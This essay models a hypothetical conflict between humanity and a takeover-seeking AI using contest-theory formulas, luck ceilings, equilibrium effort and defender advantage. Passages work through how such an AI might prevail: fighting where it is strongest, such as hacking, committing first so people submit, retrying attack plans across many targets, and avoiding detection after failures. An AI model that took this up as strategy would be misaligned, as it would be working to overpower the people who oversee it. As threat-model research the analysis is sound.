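An AI can therefore be far more intelligent than people and still be the underdog. It becomes the favourite when θ exceeds the human side's advantage in resources, whatever the value of m. An AI that controls nothing loses however high θ is. So forecasters need to estimate what the AI controls when the conflict starts, which could be a few rented servers or a large part of the world's industry.

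θ also describes the whole effort, of which thinking is only a part. Suppose thinking takes up half the time of a weapons project and an AI does that half ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so θ is about 1.8, and even instant thinking would raise it only to 2. On the other hand, a better design could make each finished weapon much more effective, which would push θ up again.

Some economists put the advantage outside the power. In a version that Jia and colleagues describe, each side's score is its input raised to the power m, then multiplied by that side's own weight. They give the example of a trial, where the side arguing for the truth may persuade more easily with the same effort. A weight of 10 in this version equals a θ of 100 when m is 0.5, but only 3.2 when m is 2. The two versions agree only at m = 1, so reading a published weight as θ can be badly misleading.

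Models of conflict over AI tend to treat capability as part of the input. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a struggle between a movement that favours replacing human workers with AI and one that wants to restrict it. They combine people, money, public support and morale into one measure of relative strength, and raise it to the power 1/R, where R is a "randomness parameter" equal to 1/m. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly combines computing power, research progress and GDP into one capability gap. In both models, neither side can change the noise in the contest by becoming more capable.

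### Intelligence as a reduction of noise

That assumption is questionable, because some noise comes from the sides themselves. An army may misread a map, and a program may have a bug. A more intelligent side could avoid these errors, but a storm or an earthquake would still happen.

The ratio form cannot represent this distinction, because m is the same for all contestants. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Parametric Contest Success Functions*, separate formulas in which each contestant has its own parameter from those in which all contestants share one. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022), in *Simple equilibria in general contests*, go further and let the random part of performance follow a different distribution for each player. They call this random part "skill", though they note that most of the literature calls it noise.

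A simple model shows what one side gains by removing its own errors. Suppose that the logarithm of each side's performance is the logarithm of its effective input plus normally distributed noise. If r is the AI's effective ratio, its chance of winning is

Φ( ln r / √(σ_A² + σ_H² + σ_W²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The three σ terms are the standard deviations of the AI's errors, the human side's errors and chance in the world.

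If all three are 1, an AI with an effective ratio of 10 wins 90.8% of the time. If it eliminates its own errors, it wins 94.8% of the time. Its remaining losses come from chance events in the world and unusually good performances by people.

For an AI with an effective ratio of 0.1, the same improvement lowers the chance of winning from 9.2% to 5.2%, because an underdog needs surprises and the improvement removes a source of them. At an effective ratio of 1, the chance stays at 50%.

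This calculation changes only the spread of the AI's performance, but real errors usually lower its typical level too. A plan with ten steps that must all succeed works 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time, and 99% of the time if each step works 99.9% of the time. Most of the benefit of making fewer errors is better average performance, which belongs in θ. Someone who argues that an AI would win because it doesn't make mistakes is therefore mostly arguing for a high θ, and shouldn't count the same improvement again as a large reduction in noise.

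### The luck ceiling

Suppose that pure luck decides a share λ of conflicts, with both sides equally likely to benefit, and that the ratio form applies to the rest. If q is the stronger side's chance under the ratio form, its overall chance is

(1 − λ)q + λ/2.

Since q can't exceed 1, no advantage lifts the overall chance above 1 − λ/2.

| Share of pure luck (λ) | Tenfold advantage, m = 1 | Thousandfold advantage, m = 1 | Ceiling |
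|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2% | 90.1% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95% |
| 50% | 70.5% | 74.95% | 75% |

A higher θ or m brings the stronger side's odds of winning closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling. The weaker side always has at least a λ/2 chance, as in the solar storm example.

Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017), in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules*, study this mixture with m = 1. They use λ for the share that effort decides, the reverse of the convention here. The mixture is scale-invariant but does not satisfy independence from irrelevant alternatives.

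They also prove that when the sides are equal, a mixture in which effort decides half of all contests responds to extra effort exactly as the ratio form with m = 0.5 does. The two formulas stay close for small advantages. A side with twice its rival's input wins 58.3% of the time under the mixture and 58.6% under the ratio form, a difference that would take well over 100,000 contests to detect. With a thousand times its rival's input, it wins 75% of the time under the mixture and 97% under the ratio form. We can therefore learn very little from nearly equal opponents about whether the odds of winning have a ceiling.

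Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, proposes another way to separate luck from effort. With two sides, side 1's chance of winning is

(x₁ + α) / (x₁ + x₂ + 2α),

where α is the noise parameter. It works like a number of free lottery tickets for each side, as in Yu's headstarts with m = 1. One attraction for theorists is that this contest always has an equilibrium in which each side settles on a single level of effort.

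The formula is equivalent to a mixture in which pure luck decides a share 2α/(x₁ + x₂ + 2α) of contests. If α is 1, that share is half when the inputs add up to 2 units, 10% when they add up to 18, and 1% when they add up to 198. Amegashie's noise therefore creates no lasting ceiling, which would exist only if the share decided by luck stayed fixed as the inputs grew.

Games give some idea of how large that share can be. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) calculated Elo ratings for players of chess, poker, backgammon and other games. Ratings spread out more when skill matters more. The researchers replaced randomly chosen chess results with coin flips until the spread matched that of poker, which required replacing 75% of them. When they simulated a game that the better player always wins, they had to replace 85% of the results to match poker.

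Taken literally, an 85% share of luck means that even a perfect poker player wins only 57.5% of games. But the study matched the spread of ratings among existing players, so a much stronger player might beat them more often than that. The limit also applies only to single games, and someone who wins 57.5% of them has about a 94% chance of being ahead after 101. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* likewise reports that skill prevails in poker after about a hundred games.

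In a conflict with an AI, λ might depend on how intelligent the AI is. An army that can forecast the weather can plan around it, so less of the outcome depends on luck. A superior AI could likewise turn some of what people regard as luck into an advantage, limited by the error that remains in the best possible forecast. The ceiling should therefore include only the luck that remains for the AI.

### Intelligence as a change in decisiveness

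A clever side may also be able to choose m, which sets how much an advantage counts. A high m helps whichever side has the larger effective input. In the first table, raising m from 0.5 to 2 increases the AI's chance of winning from 76% to 99% when its effective ratio is 10, but lowers it from 24% to 1% when its effective ratio is 0.1.

A clever but poorly resourced AI would therefore prefer a low m. If its effective ratio is 0.1, moving the conflict from m = 2 to m = 0.5 improves its odds as much as becoming 5.6 times more effective would at m = 2. It might try to lower m by forcing a quick, confused engagement instead of a long campaign in which luck averages out. If the AI had the larger effective input, people would prefer a low m for the same reason. Much therefore depends on which side can refuse the kind of conflict the other prefers.

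Lowering m has a limit, because even at m = 0 the underdog only gets an even chance. To become the favourite, it has to change the effective ratio, which it can do by choosing where to fight. Suppose an AI has a θ of 10 in conventional warfare and 1,000 in breaking into computer systems, with a hundredth of the human side's resources in both. Moving the conflict to computers raises its effective ratio from 0.1 to 10, and it then prefers a high m. So a good choice of battlefield can help mainly by raising θ, even though it looks like a choice about decisiveness.

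*Choosing your own luck* presents a related model in which each contestant chooses both a costly effort and the noise in its own performance. The noise can take any form that leaves average performance unchanged and never pushes performance below zero.

This freedom is valuable. Suppose the weaker side's performance averages 1, the stronger side always performs at exactly 4, and the better performance wins. If the weaker side always performs at exactly 1, it always loses. If it instead takes a gamble that yields just over 4 almost a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, its average is still 1, but it wins almost a quarter of the time.

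The stronger side can respond by becoming less predictable. If its performance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, its average is still 4, but no gamble gives the weaker side more than a one-in-eight chance. An AI that removed all the noise from its performance could therefore make itself easier to beat, if people knew what to expect and could gamble on a single bold plan.

### What one assumed result can fix

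In an early exchange on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, people tried to choose m for a contest between intelligent systems. In his post "The Power of Information", Phil Goetz looked for a function that converts an amount of information into an amount of power, for use in a model of competing, self-improving computer programs. He hoped to fit the function to historical data.

A commenter suggested using Hirshleifer's two forms with information as the only input. To estimate the exponent s in the ratio form, the commenter cited a belief in the US military that victory requires a 3 to 1 advantage in forces, and assumed that such an advantage wins 90% of the time. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so s = 2, because 3² = 9.

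Goetz welcomed the exponent but doubted the difference form. He thought that form could give an opponent from 2009 the same advantage over one from 2005 as an opponent from 1600 had over one from 1000. Another commenter doubted that history would reveal a single function and recommended trying four or five very different ones.

One assumed result fixes the exponent if the ratio form is right, the input is right, both sides are equally effective and there is no pure luck. The exponent is only as reliable as that assumed result. If a 3 to 1 advantage wins 80% of the time, s is 1.26, and the weaker side's chance at 1,000 to 1 is 1 in 6,100. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, s is 2.68, and the chance at 1,000 to 1 is 1 in 110 million.

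We can't tell from the result whether those other conditions hold. For example, the difference form fits a 90% chance of winning with 3 units against 1 as well as the ratio form does. The ratio form can also fit this assumed result exactly under different assumptions about luck and effectiveness.

| Assumption | Implied exponent | Weaker side's chance at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No pure luck, equal effectiveness | 2 | 1 in 1 million |
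| Luck decides 10% of contests | 2.6 | 1 in 20 |
| Luck decides 20% of contests | infinite | 1 in 10 |
| Weaker side gets twice as much from each unit | 5.4 | 1 in 420 trillion |

The last row matters because military planners usually apply the 3 to 1 rule to attacks on a prepared defender, who may well fight more effectively with the same forces.

An exponent for troops also may not apply to information. One commenter pointed out that a random number generator produces plenty of information in the technical sense, none of which helps to win battles. Goetz replied that he meant non-random information and expected power to be proportional to the logarithm of its amount. If one side has a trillion bits and the other a billion, the ratio of the logarithms is 12 to 9. With s = 2, the better-informed side wins 64% of the time. If the formula uses the amounts themselves, its odds are a million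 to one.

A single result can't separate m from θ either. Suppose an AI wins 90.9% of contests in which it has the same resources as people. This fits both θ = 10 with m = 1 and θ = 3.2 with m = 2. With a hundredth of the resources, the AI would win 9.1% of the time in the first case and 0.1% in the second. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the AI's resources while keeping its intelligence the same.

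## How much each side fights, and when the weaker side gives up

An AI that is ten times as effective as people could win more often, or win as often as before with less effort. People who expect to lose might fight harder or not fight at all. To account for these decisions, we can assume that both sides choose their inputs at the same time, each to maximise its own expected payoff. A stake of 100 means that certain victory is worth 100 units of input.

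### Equilibrium in the ratio form

If p is a side's chance of winning and x is its input, one more unit raises that chance by about m·p(1 − p)/x. The side stops adding input when the value of this gain, V·m·p(1 − p)/x, has fallen to the cost of the unit, which is 1. The equilibrium inputs are therefore

x_AI = m·p(1 − p)·V_AI and x_H = m·p(1 − p)·V_H.

Since p(1 − p) is the same for both sides, their inputs are in the same ratio as their stakes. The AI's odds of winning are then

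(θ · V_AI / V_H)^m.

If the stakes are equal, both sides commit the same input and the odds are θ^m. The next table shows the results when m is 1 and each side has a stake of 100.

| θ | Input of each side | AI's chance | AI's expected payoff | People's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 90.9% | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0% | 98.0 | 0.01 |

Very unequal contestants put in less effort than equal ones, which is called the discouragement effect. People cut back because another unit of input is unlikely to change the result, and the AI cuts back because it has almost won already. Both reduce their inputs by the same proportion, so the AI's odds remain equal to θ. The AI's advantage also lets it use fewer resources, since at θ = 10 it puts in a third of what it would against an equal.

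This makes the AI's total resources less important than they were with fixed inputs. At θ = 10, an AI with 8.3 units can do as well as one with 8,000, because neither would commit more than 8.3. The total matters only below that level. If the AI had 1 unit, people would do best to commit 21.6, and the AI would win 31.6% of the time.

### Unequal stakes and the paradox of power

A side that cares more about winning can make up for being less effective. If θ is 10, m is 1 and people value survival five times as much as the AI values victory, the AI's odds fall from 10:1 to 2:1, and its chance of winning falls from 91% to 67%. People become the favourites only if their stake is more than ten times the AI's.

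If people have a stake of 500 and the AI has a stake of 100, people commit 111 units in equilibrium and the AI commits 22. People's higher stake helps them less if they can't raise 111 units, or if each person leaves the fighting to others. The AI's stake may also be high, for example if it expects people to shut it down if it loses.

Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) gives another reason for the weaker side to fight harder. He observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, and attributed this to their greater incentive to invest in conflict. In his model, each side divides fixed resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how they split what they jointly produce. Heley (2022) re-implements the model in code in a work also titled *The Paradox of Power*.

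In the simplest version, total output is the sum of what each side produces. If m is 1 and the sides have 60 and 40 units of resources, each puts 25 into fighting and the rest into production. They split the output equally, so the richer side's extra 20 units give it no lead. With 100 units against 10, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and the richer side puts in only 23. The richer side gets 70% of the output, although it started with 91% of the resources.

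The paradox disappears when conflict is decisive enough. In the last example, m would have to be about 3 for the richer side's share of output to match its share of resources. The paradox may also depend on who is fighting. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models groups that fight each other while their members fight over the group's resources. In this model, the paradox holds within groups but not between them. A conflict between humanity and an AI would be between groups, so it is risky to count on the paradox to protect people.

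### When fighting every time stops being worthwhile

The equilibrium above exists only if the weaker side does at least as well by fighting as by giving up. If p_w is its chance of winning, its expected payoff is V·p_w·(1 − m(1 − p_w)), which is negative unless

m ≤ 1 + p_w / (1 − p_w).

m can be at most 1 plus the weaker side's odds. The limit is 2 for equal sides. With equal stakes, it falls to 1.08 at θ = 10 and 1.01 at θ = 100, so in a very unequal contest, even an m slightly above 1 exceeds the limit.

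Above the limit, no pair of fixed inputs is an equilibrium. If people always gave up, the AI would commit almost nothing, and a small attack would then succeed, but if they always attacked, the AI would commit enough that attacking would not be worthwhile. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a side chooses its input at random with particular probabilities. Ewerhart notes that ratio-form contests can have an equilibrium in which only one side randomizes.

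For example, suppose m is 2, θ is 10 and both stakes are 100. People commit nothing 90% of the time and 50 units the other 10%. The AI always commits 5 units, which are as effective as 50 human units. People have an even chance when they commit 50 units, so they win 5% of all conflicts. If both sides had committed equal, fixed inputs, people would have won 1%.

In the all-pay auction, where the larger effective input is certain to win, both sides have to be unpredictable. Levine and Mattozzi (2021), in *Success in contests*, explain that when a tie is likely, either side can gain a large increase in its chance of winning by committing very slightly more. With θ = 10 and stakes of 100, the equilibrium has these strategies:

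- The AI commits a random amount between 0 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely. This is as effective as 0 to 100 human units.
- People commit nothing 90% of the time. Otherwise they commit a random amount between 0 and 100 units, again with every amount equally likely.

Within these ranges, each extra unit raises either side's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth exactly what the unit costs, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy. When people do fight, they have the larger effective input half the time, so they win 5% of all conflicts, or 1/(2θ) in general.

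The table below shows people's chances of winning at θ = 10, both when inputs are fixed and equal and when the two sides have equal stakes and choose their own inputs.

| m | Fixed equal inputs | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| All-pay auction | 0% | 5.0% |

A high m leaves the weaker side almost no chance of winning if inputs are fixed. But when each side chooses its input, the weaker side's chance barely changes once m is above about 1.5, and it depends much more on θ than on the exact value of m. The stakes also matter. If people valued winning five times as much as the AI did, they would win 25% of all-pay auctions at θ = 10.

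People have this 5% chance only because the AI wants to save resources. An AI that always committed 10 units or more would never lose, because people would have to spend their whole stake to match it. It would also never lose if it could see what people had committed before choosing its own input. So the argument that people keep a chance because an AI would underinvest holds only if the AI wants to save resources and is uncertain about what people will do.

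Levine and Mattozzi also study an all-pay auction in which the lower bidder still has a fixed chance of winning, as in an election where corruption might change the result. If that chance is 5%, people's overall chance of winning at θ = 10 rises from 5% to 9.5%.

They also show that lower costs don't always lead to victory. In one of their examples, a contestant has lower costs than its rival at every level of effort, but loses for certain in equilibrium. Its first unit of effort is free, and each further unit costs more than it is worth. The rival's first two units aren't free, but each costs less than the gain it brings. An AI that is very efficient at a small scale but runs short of chips or factories as it expands could be in a similar position. This can't happen if one contestant's costs are a fixed fraction of the other's, as a constant θ implies. In that case, the contestant with lower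 costs always gets a higher payoff relative to its stake.

### Complete submission

A side submits if it commits nothing while its opponent commits something. This can't happen in equilibrium under the ratio form, because an opponent facing no resistance would cut its own input to almost nothing. The difference form allows it, as in Hirshleifer's example with stakes of 400 and 100 and a k of 0.04.

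When the two sides are level, one more unit raises either side's chance of winning by k/4, or one percentage point. For a side with a stake of 100, that gain is worth 1, the same as the unit's cost, so this side has no reason to fight. The side with a stake of 400 stops at about 66 units, when the next unit would add only a quarter of a point. It then has a 93.3% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 307, while the other side's expected payoff is 6.7. Drawing level would cost the other side 66 units and raise its chance by 43 points, which are worth only 43 to it.

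Ewerhart shows that multiplying a side's effectiveness by four changes the contest in the same way as multiplying its stake by four. An AI with θ = 4 and the same stake of 100 as its opponents would therefore also win 93.3% of the time, using only 16.5 units. With θ = 10, it would win 97.4% of the time.

However, submission becomes much less likely when people have more to lose. If both stakes are 200, people are certain to submit only if θ is at least 19. Below that, Ewerhart's analysis implies that at least one side randomises. In a pattern he calls insurgency, the stronger side commits a fixed amount, and the weaker side usually submits but sometimes launches an attack large enough that it would probably win. People fighting for survival would presumably have stakes far above the level at which the model predicts submission.

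The order of moves can also make people give up. In the ratio form with m = 1, θ = 10 and stakes of 100, suppose the AI visibly commits 10 units before people decide. The first unit people committed would raise their chance of winning by slightly less than one percentage point, which is worth less than the unit itself, so they would do better not to resist. The AI would then win for certain with 10 units. When both sides choose at once, it uses 8.3 units and wins 90.9% of the time, so it would have a good reason to commit first if it could do so credibly.

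### How robust the discouragement effect is

In a 2015 survey of contest experiments, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta write that greater inequality is recognised in theory to lower total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, quote that survey but argue that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation, at least for contests decided in a single round.

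Whether inequality lowers total spending depends on how the contestants become unequal. In a lottery where both are equally effective and have stakes of 100, they spend 50 in total. If the stakes change to 150 and 50, total spending falls to 37.5, but if they change to 200 and 100, it rises to 66.7.

Drugov and Ryvkin also find that it is unusual for both contestants to cut back, as they do in the ratio form when θ increases. In most of the models they examine, a small inequality moves the favourite's and the underdog's efforts in opposite directions. In one of these models, a favourite with a 5% advantage increases her effort by 5% and the underdog reduces hers by slightly less than 5%, so total effort rises a little. That example depends on restricting the players' choices, because the underdog would do better by contributing nothing if she were free to.

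Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, defends a more general version of the effect, in which inequality reliably discourages effort across a large family of contests, including the standard models behind the ratio form. So the prediction is reasonable for an AI whose advantage is a higher θ in a ratio-form contest, but it need not hold in every conflict.

### Evidence from sport and the laboratory

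The best-known field evidence comes from professional golf. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport at the time. When Woods played, the others needed about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well he was playing. Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained the higher scores.

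A full tournament takes about 280 strokes, so even a real effect of this size would be small. Others have questioned whether it is real. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2006 and found that highly ranked golfers played 0.87 strokes worse in the first round when Woods took part, or 0.68 strokes worse after adding tournaments that Brown had left out.

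The dispute is largely about how precise these estimates are. Golfers in the same tournament face the same grass and hole positions, so a difficult course can worsen all their scores at once. When Babington and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of the 0.68 estimate rose from 0.26 to 0.35, which leaves it on the edge of statistical significance. Over the whole tournament, they estimated an effect of 1.1 strokes with a standard error of 1.0, which is consistent with no effect but also with one larger than Brown's. Brown had reported that changing the assumption about these shared conditions made little difference to her findings.

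Babington and colleagues looked for the same pattern among rivals of the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, and found no reliable effect on the highly ranked ones. In men's downhill races, unranked skiers were about 8 percentage points more likely to finish when Maier competed.

Golf is an imperfect test, because coming second still pays. The winner of a men's tournament gets 18% of the prize money, the runner-up gets 10.8%, and about half the field gets something. Players with no hope of beating Woods therefore still had good reasons to try, whereas second place in a conflict with an AI over control might be worth nothing.

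Chess lets researchers separate the effect of playing against a star from the effect of competing in the same tournament. Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, found that players always did worse in games against the star. In their other games, the star's presence improved their performance when the skill gap was small and harmed it when the gap was large. The games against the star are closer to a conflict between people and an AI, though players could do worse in them because of nerves as well as reduced effort.

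Laboratory experiments can measure effort directly, as the money subjects spend on winning. Subjects usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts, and sometimes more than could ever be worthwhile. This suggests that people might resist an AI even when the model predicts they will give up. But in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) had subjects with different abilities compete in lotteries, and found that they invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal one. Against a weaker opponent, they invested the same amount as against an equal one. March and Sahm suggest that people dislike being disappointed and therefore invest less when they expect to lose.

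If a conflict with an AI followed this pattern, the AI's odds would be better than θ, because people would cut back and the AI would not. Suppose θ is 10, people reduce their input from 25 units to 8.3, as in the equilibrium, and the AI keeps committing 25. Its odds would then be 30 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and people's chance of winning would fall from 9.1% to 3.2%.

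## Defender advantage, many targets and repeated battles

In many conflicts, one side has an advantage because it is defending something it already holds, such as a fortress, a patent or a data centre. Most conflicts also involve more than one battle, and the chance of winning the conflict can be very different from the chance of winning any one battle.

### Where to put a defence advantage

Suppose people are defending against an AI and their position is worth a factor of 3, written d. One option is to use it as a weight outside the power, so that the AI's odds become

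(θ · x_AI / x_H)^m / d.

Rai and Sarin trace this form to the economists Clark and Riis, who derived it in 1998. Clark and Riis kept the scale invariance of Skaperdas's axioms but dropped the requirement that equal inputs give equal chances, because contestants also differ in personal characteristics. Another option is to count every human unit as d units, which puts the factor inside the power:

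(θ · x_AI / (d · x_H))^m.

The table shows the AI's chance of winning when θ is 10 and both sides have the same input.

| m | No defence advantage | Weight of 3 on the odds | Multiplier of 3 on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 51% | 65% |
| 1 | 91% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 92% |

A weight of 3 divides the odds by 3 whatever the value of m, which matters less when m is high and the odds are already lopsided. In an all-pay auction, the weight has no effect, whereas a multiplier of 3 would let people beat an AI with a θ of 2 every time.

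A third option is a head start, which adds a fixed amount to the defenders' input. If m is 1 and people have a head start of 20 units, an AI with θ = 10 wins 32% of the time when each side commits 1 unit, 77% when each commits 10, and 89% when each commits 100. Rai and Sarin derive a formula of this type in which each side has its own head start. If neither side commits anything, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined head starts, so a defender with three times the attacker's head start wins 75% of the time. They assume that multiplying all the inputs and head starts by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, but admit they have no real justification for this.

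A fortification fits the multiplier best, because it makes each defender harder to hit and so worth several attackers. Legal possession is closer to a weight, because when a court initially presumes in favour of the current owner, the presumption works like prior odds that the challenger's evidence has to overcome.

Control of hardware looks more like a head start. People own the data centres and power stations before a conflict begins, and an AI with few resources of its own would have to overcome that advantage first. A head start matters less as inputs grow, but some kinds of control don't fade in this way. If people could always switch off half of the AI's computers, they would halve its input at any scale, which is a multiplier of 2 in their favour.

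### The three-to-one rule

The best-known figure for a defence advantage is the military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes it as a longstanding rule of thumb about the concentration of forces needed to break through at a single point. Attackers need more strength partly because troops are more exposed when they advance than when they stay behind cover.

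It is unclear what chance of success the 3 to 1 advantage is supposed to give. If it gives an even chance, the defence multiplier is 3. If it gives a 90% chance, as the LessWrong commenter assumed, then m = 2 explains the rule without any defence advantage. With m = 2, an AI that has θ = 10 and the same resources as people would win 92% of the time if the defence multiplier is 3 and 99% of the time if there is no defence advantage, so it is about eight times as likely to lose in the first case.

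The rule was controversial towards the end of the Cold War, when analysts were estimating how large a force NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion. The political scientist John Mearsheimer responded to its critics in a 1989 article.

Historical battles can't easily settle the matter, because the total sizes of the armies are a poor guide to the ratio at the point of attack. Suppose a defender spreads 100 units evenly over ten sectors. An attacker who also has 100 units can send 30 against one sector and keep 70 for the other nine. If the attack succeeds, the attacker has won with a three-to-one advantage in that sector, even though the two armies are the same size.

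Commanders also choose when to attack. If they attack at 2 to 1 only where the defenders are exhausted or badly placed, the records will contain many victories at 2 to 1, even if attacks at that ratio would usually fail against an average position. The ratio of headcounts may also differ greatly from the ratio of fighting strength. For these reasons, 3 is a weak estimate of the defence multiplier even for ground combat, and there is little reason to expect the same number when the attacker is breaking into computers.

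### From one battle to a war

If an AI has a 55% chance of winning each battle, and whoever wins most of 101 battles wins the war, the AI has about an 84% chance of winning the war. With 11 battles the figure is 63%, and with 1,001 it is 99.9%. These figures assume that the battles are independent.

Adding battles makes a conflict more decisive. At m = 0.5, a side with one and a half times its rival's input wins 55% of battles. For the same ratio to give that side an 84% chance in a single battle, m would have to be about 4. For nearly equal sides, the decisiveness of the war grows with the square root of the number of battles, so an estimate of m from single battles can be far too low for a war.

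A weaker side that hopes to be lucky has a much lower chance of winning most of a series of battles than of winning a single one. If it had 1 chance in 11 of winning each battle, it would have only about 1 chance in 5,700 of winning most of 11 battles.

These figures hold when inputs are fixed, but a long series of battles can also change how much each side is willing to commit. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two contestants with different costs who fight several battles at once for a prize that depends on how many each wins. They prove that an equilibrium without randomising always exists if m is at most 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of battles. In that equilibrium, both contestants spread their effort evenly across the battles.

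The limit is 0.5 for three battles but only 0.02 for 101. Above the limit, such an equilibrium may still exist if the contestants aren't too unequal. It doesn't exist in the example with m = 0.5 if both sides have the same stake. By the formula in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests*, each side would have to spend about 60% of its stake over the 101 battles. A side with a 16% chance of winning would do better to give up than to spend that much, though the spending is worthwhile for a side with an 84% chance.

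### One success in fifty, or ten in a row

An attacker often doesn't need most attempts to succeed. If one success is enough and each of 50 independent attempts has a 5% chance, the attacker succeeds 92% of the time. To hold that to 10%, the defender would have to reduce the chance of each attempt to 0.2%. In a lottery contest (m = 1), the defender would need about 25 times as much input at every target, and at m = 2 about five times as much.

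A plan with many steps has the opposite problem. If it needs ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 35% of the time.

An AI trying to take control might face both situations, with many routes to success but several steps on each. The result then depends on what happens after a failure. If the AI could restart the ten-step plan after each failure and had five independent attempts, its chance of success would rise from 35% to 88%. If it could instead retry each failed step once, its chance would be 90%. But if the first failure revealed what it was doing and people shut it down, its chance would stay at 35%. Whether people notice failed attempts may therefore matter as much as how difficult they make each step.

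### When battles share their luck

All three results rely on independence, which is often unrealistic. Fifty targets may run the same software, and a thousand copies of an AI may make the same mistake.

In a simple model of this effect, a single random draw decides every battle, attempt or step the same way in a share c of conflicts. In the rest, a separate draw decides each one independently. The chance of success in any single battle, attempt or step is the same in both kinds of conflict, and c equals the correlation between any two of them.

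| Correlation (c) | Majority of 101 battles at 55% each | One success in 50 tries at 5% each | Ten steps at 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 92% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 70% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 49% | 62% |
| 1 | 55% | 5% | 90% |

Correlation between outcomes moves every result back towards the chance of success in a single try. It makes the favourite's victory in a long war less certain and removes most of the benefit of 50 attempts. The ten-step plan becomes more likely to work, because a plan that gets through the first step will probably get through the others.

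Uncertainty about the strength of the defences has a similar effect. Suppose the 5% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, one in which the targets are completely secure and one in which each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. After 50 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is just under 50%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

Models of such conflicts usually leave out this correlation. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey by Kovenock and Roberson (2010), assumes that luck is independent across battlefields, and Fan and colleagues also treat the battles as independent. Assuming independence keeps the mathematics manageable, but the table shows that the omitted correlation can lower an attacker's chance from 92% to 49%.

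### Defenders who must hold everything

Kovenock and Roberson call a side's position "weakest link" if it has to win on every battlefield, and "best shot" if it has to win on only one. Their examples of weakest-link problems include defence against terrorism, where terrorists may need to succeed at only one target to carry out a spectacular attack. People might be in the weakest-link position against an AI if one stolen weapon or one escaped copy could decide the conflict.

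Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse a contest between a defender who must hold every front and an attacker who needs to win only one. They find that if there are enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero even with a defence advantage at each one, and in equilibrium the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

Suppose a lottery decides the contest at every target, the two sides have equal stakes, and one unit of defence is worth three units of attack. In equilibrium, with up to four targets, the defender always fights and holds any given target 75% of the time.

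| Targets | Chance that the defender fights | Chance that the defender holds every target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 56% |
| 4 | 100% | 32% |
| 10 | 33% | 12% |

With four targets, the cost of defending them is exactly what the 32% chance is worth, so the defender's payoff is zero. With more than four, always fighting would lose money on average, so the defender sometimes surrenders, which lets the attacker commit less. With ten targets, the attacker commits a third as much at each one as a defender who fights, so that defender holds each target 90% of the time and all ten 35% of the time. A payoff of zero means that fighting is no better on average than giving up, but a defender who fights can still succeed.

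In this model, a defender fights every time only if the number of targets is no more than 1 plus the defender's odds of holding a single target. If people have a defence factor of 3 but face an AI with θ = 10, their odds at a single target are 0.3, so even two targets are too many. They would have to value success 30 times as much as the AI does for defending ten targets every time to be worthwhile. If the conflict is about survival, valuing success that much more isn't absurd.

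A defender can also invest in protection that covers every target at once. Kovenock and Roberson call this an infrastructure investment and give a high-tech command centre as one example. It is worthwhile when it costs less than buying the same protection separately for each target. A security update that fixes the same flaw on every computer is similar. A flaw in the shared protection exposes every target, but if each target's average chance of failing is the same either way, a defender who must hold all of them is better off when they fail together than when they fail separately.

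People in the attacker's role don't always use their advantage as the theory predicts. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017) had subjects attack and defend networks that fail if a single target falls. When a lottery decided who won each target, the theory predicted that attackers would spread their resources over all the targets, but they tended to attack only one. Other results were closer to the theory. When attackers valued success more, they spent more and won more often, and defenders spent less.

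### Wars as a tug-of-war

Some wars end when one side is far enough ahead, rather than after a set number of battles. In a tug-of-war model, the first side to win L more battles than its rival wins the war. If a side has the same odds in every battle, its odds of winning the war are those odds raised to the power L. An AI with a 55% chance of winning each battle has an 88% chance of winning a war that requires a ten-battle lead, and the war lasts about 76 battles on average.

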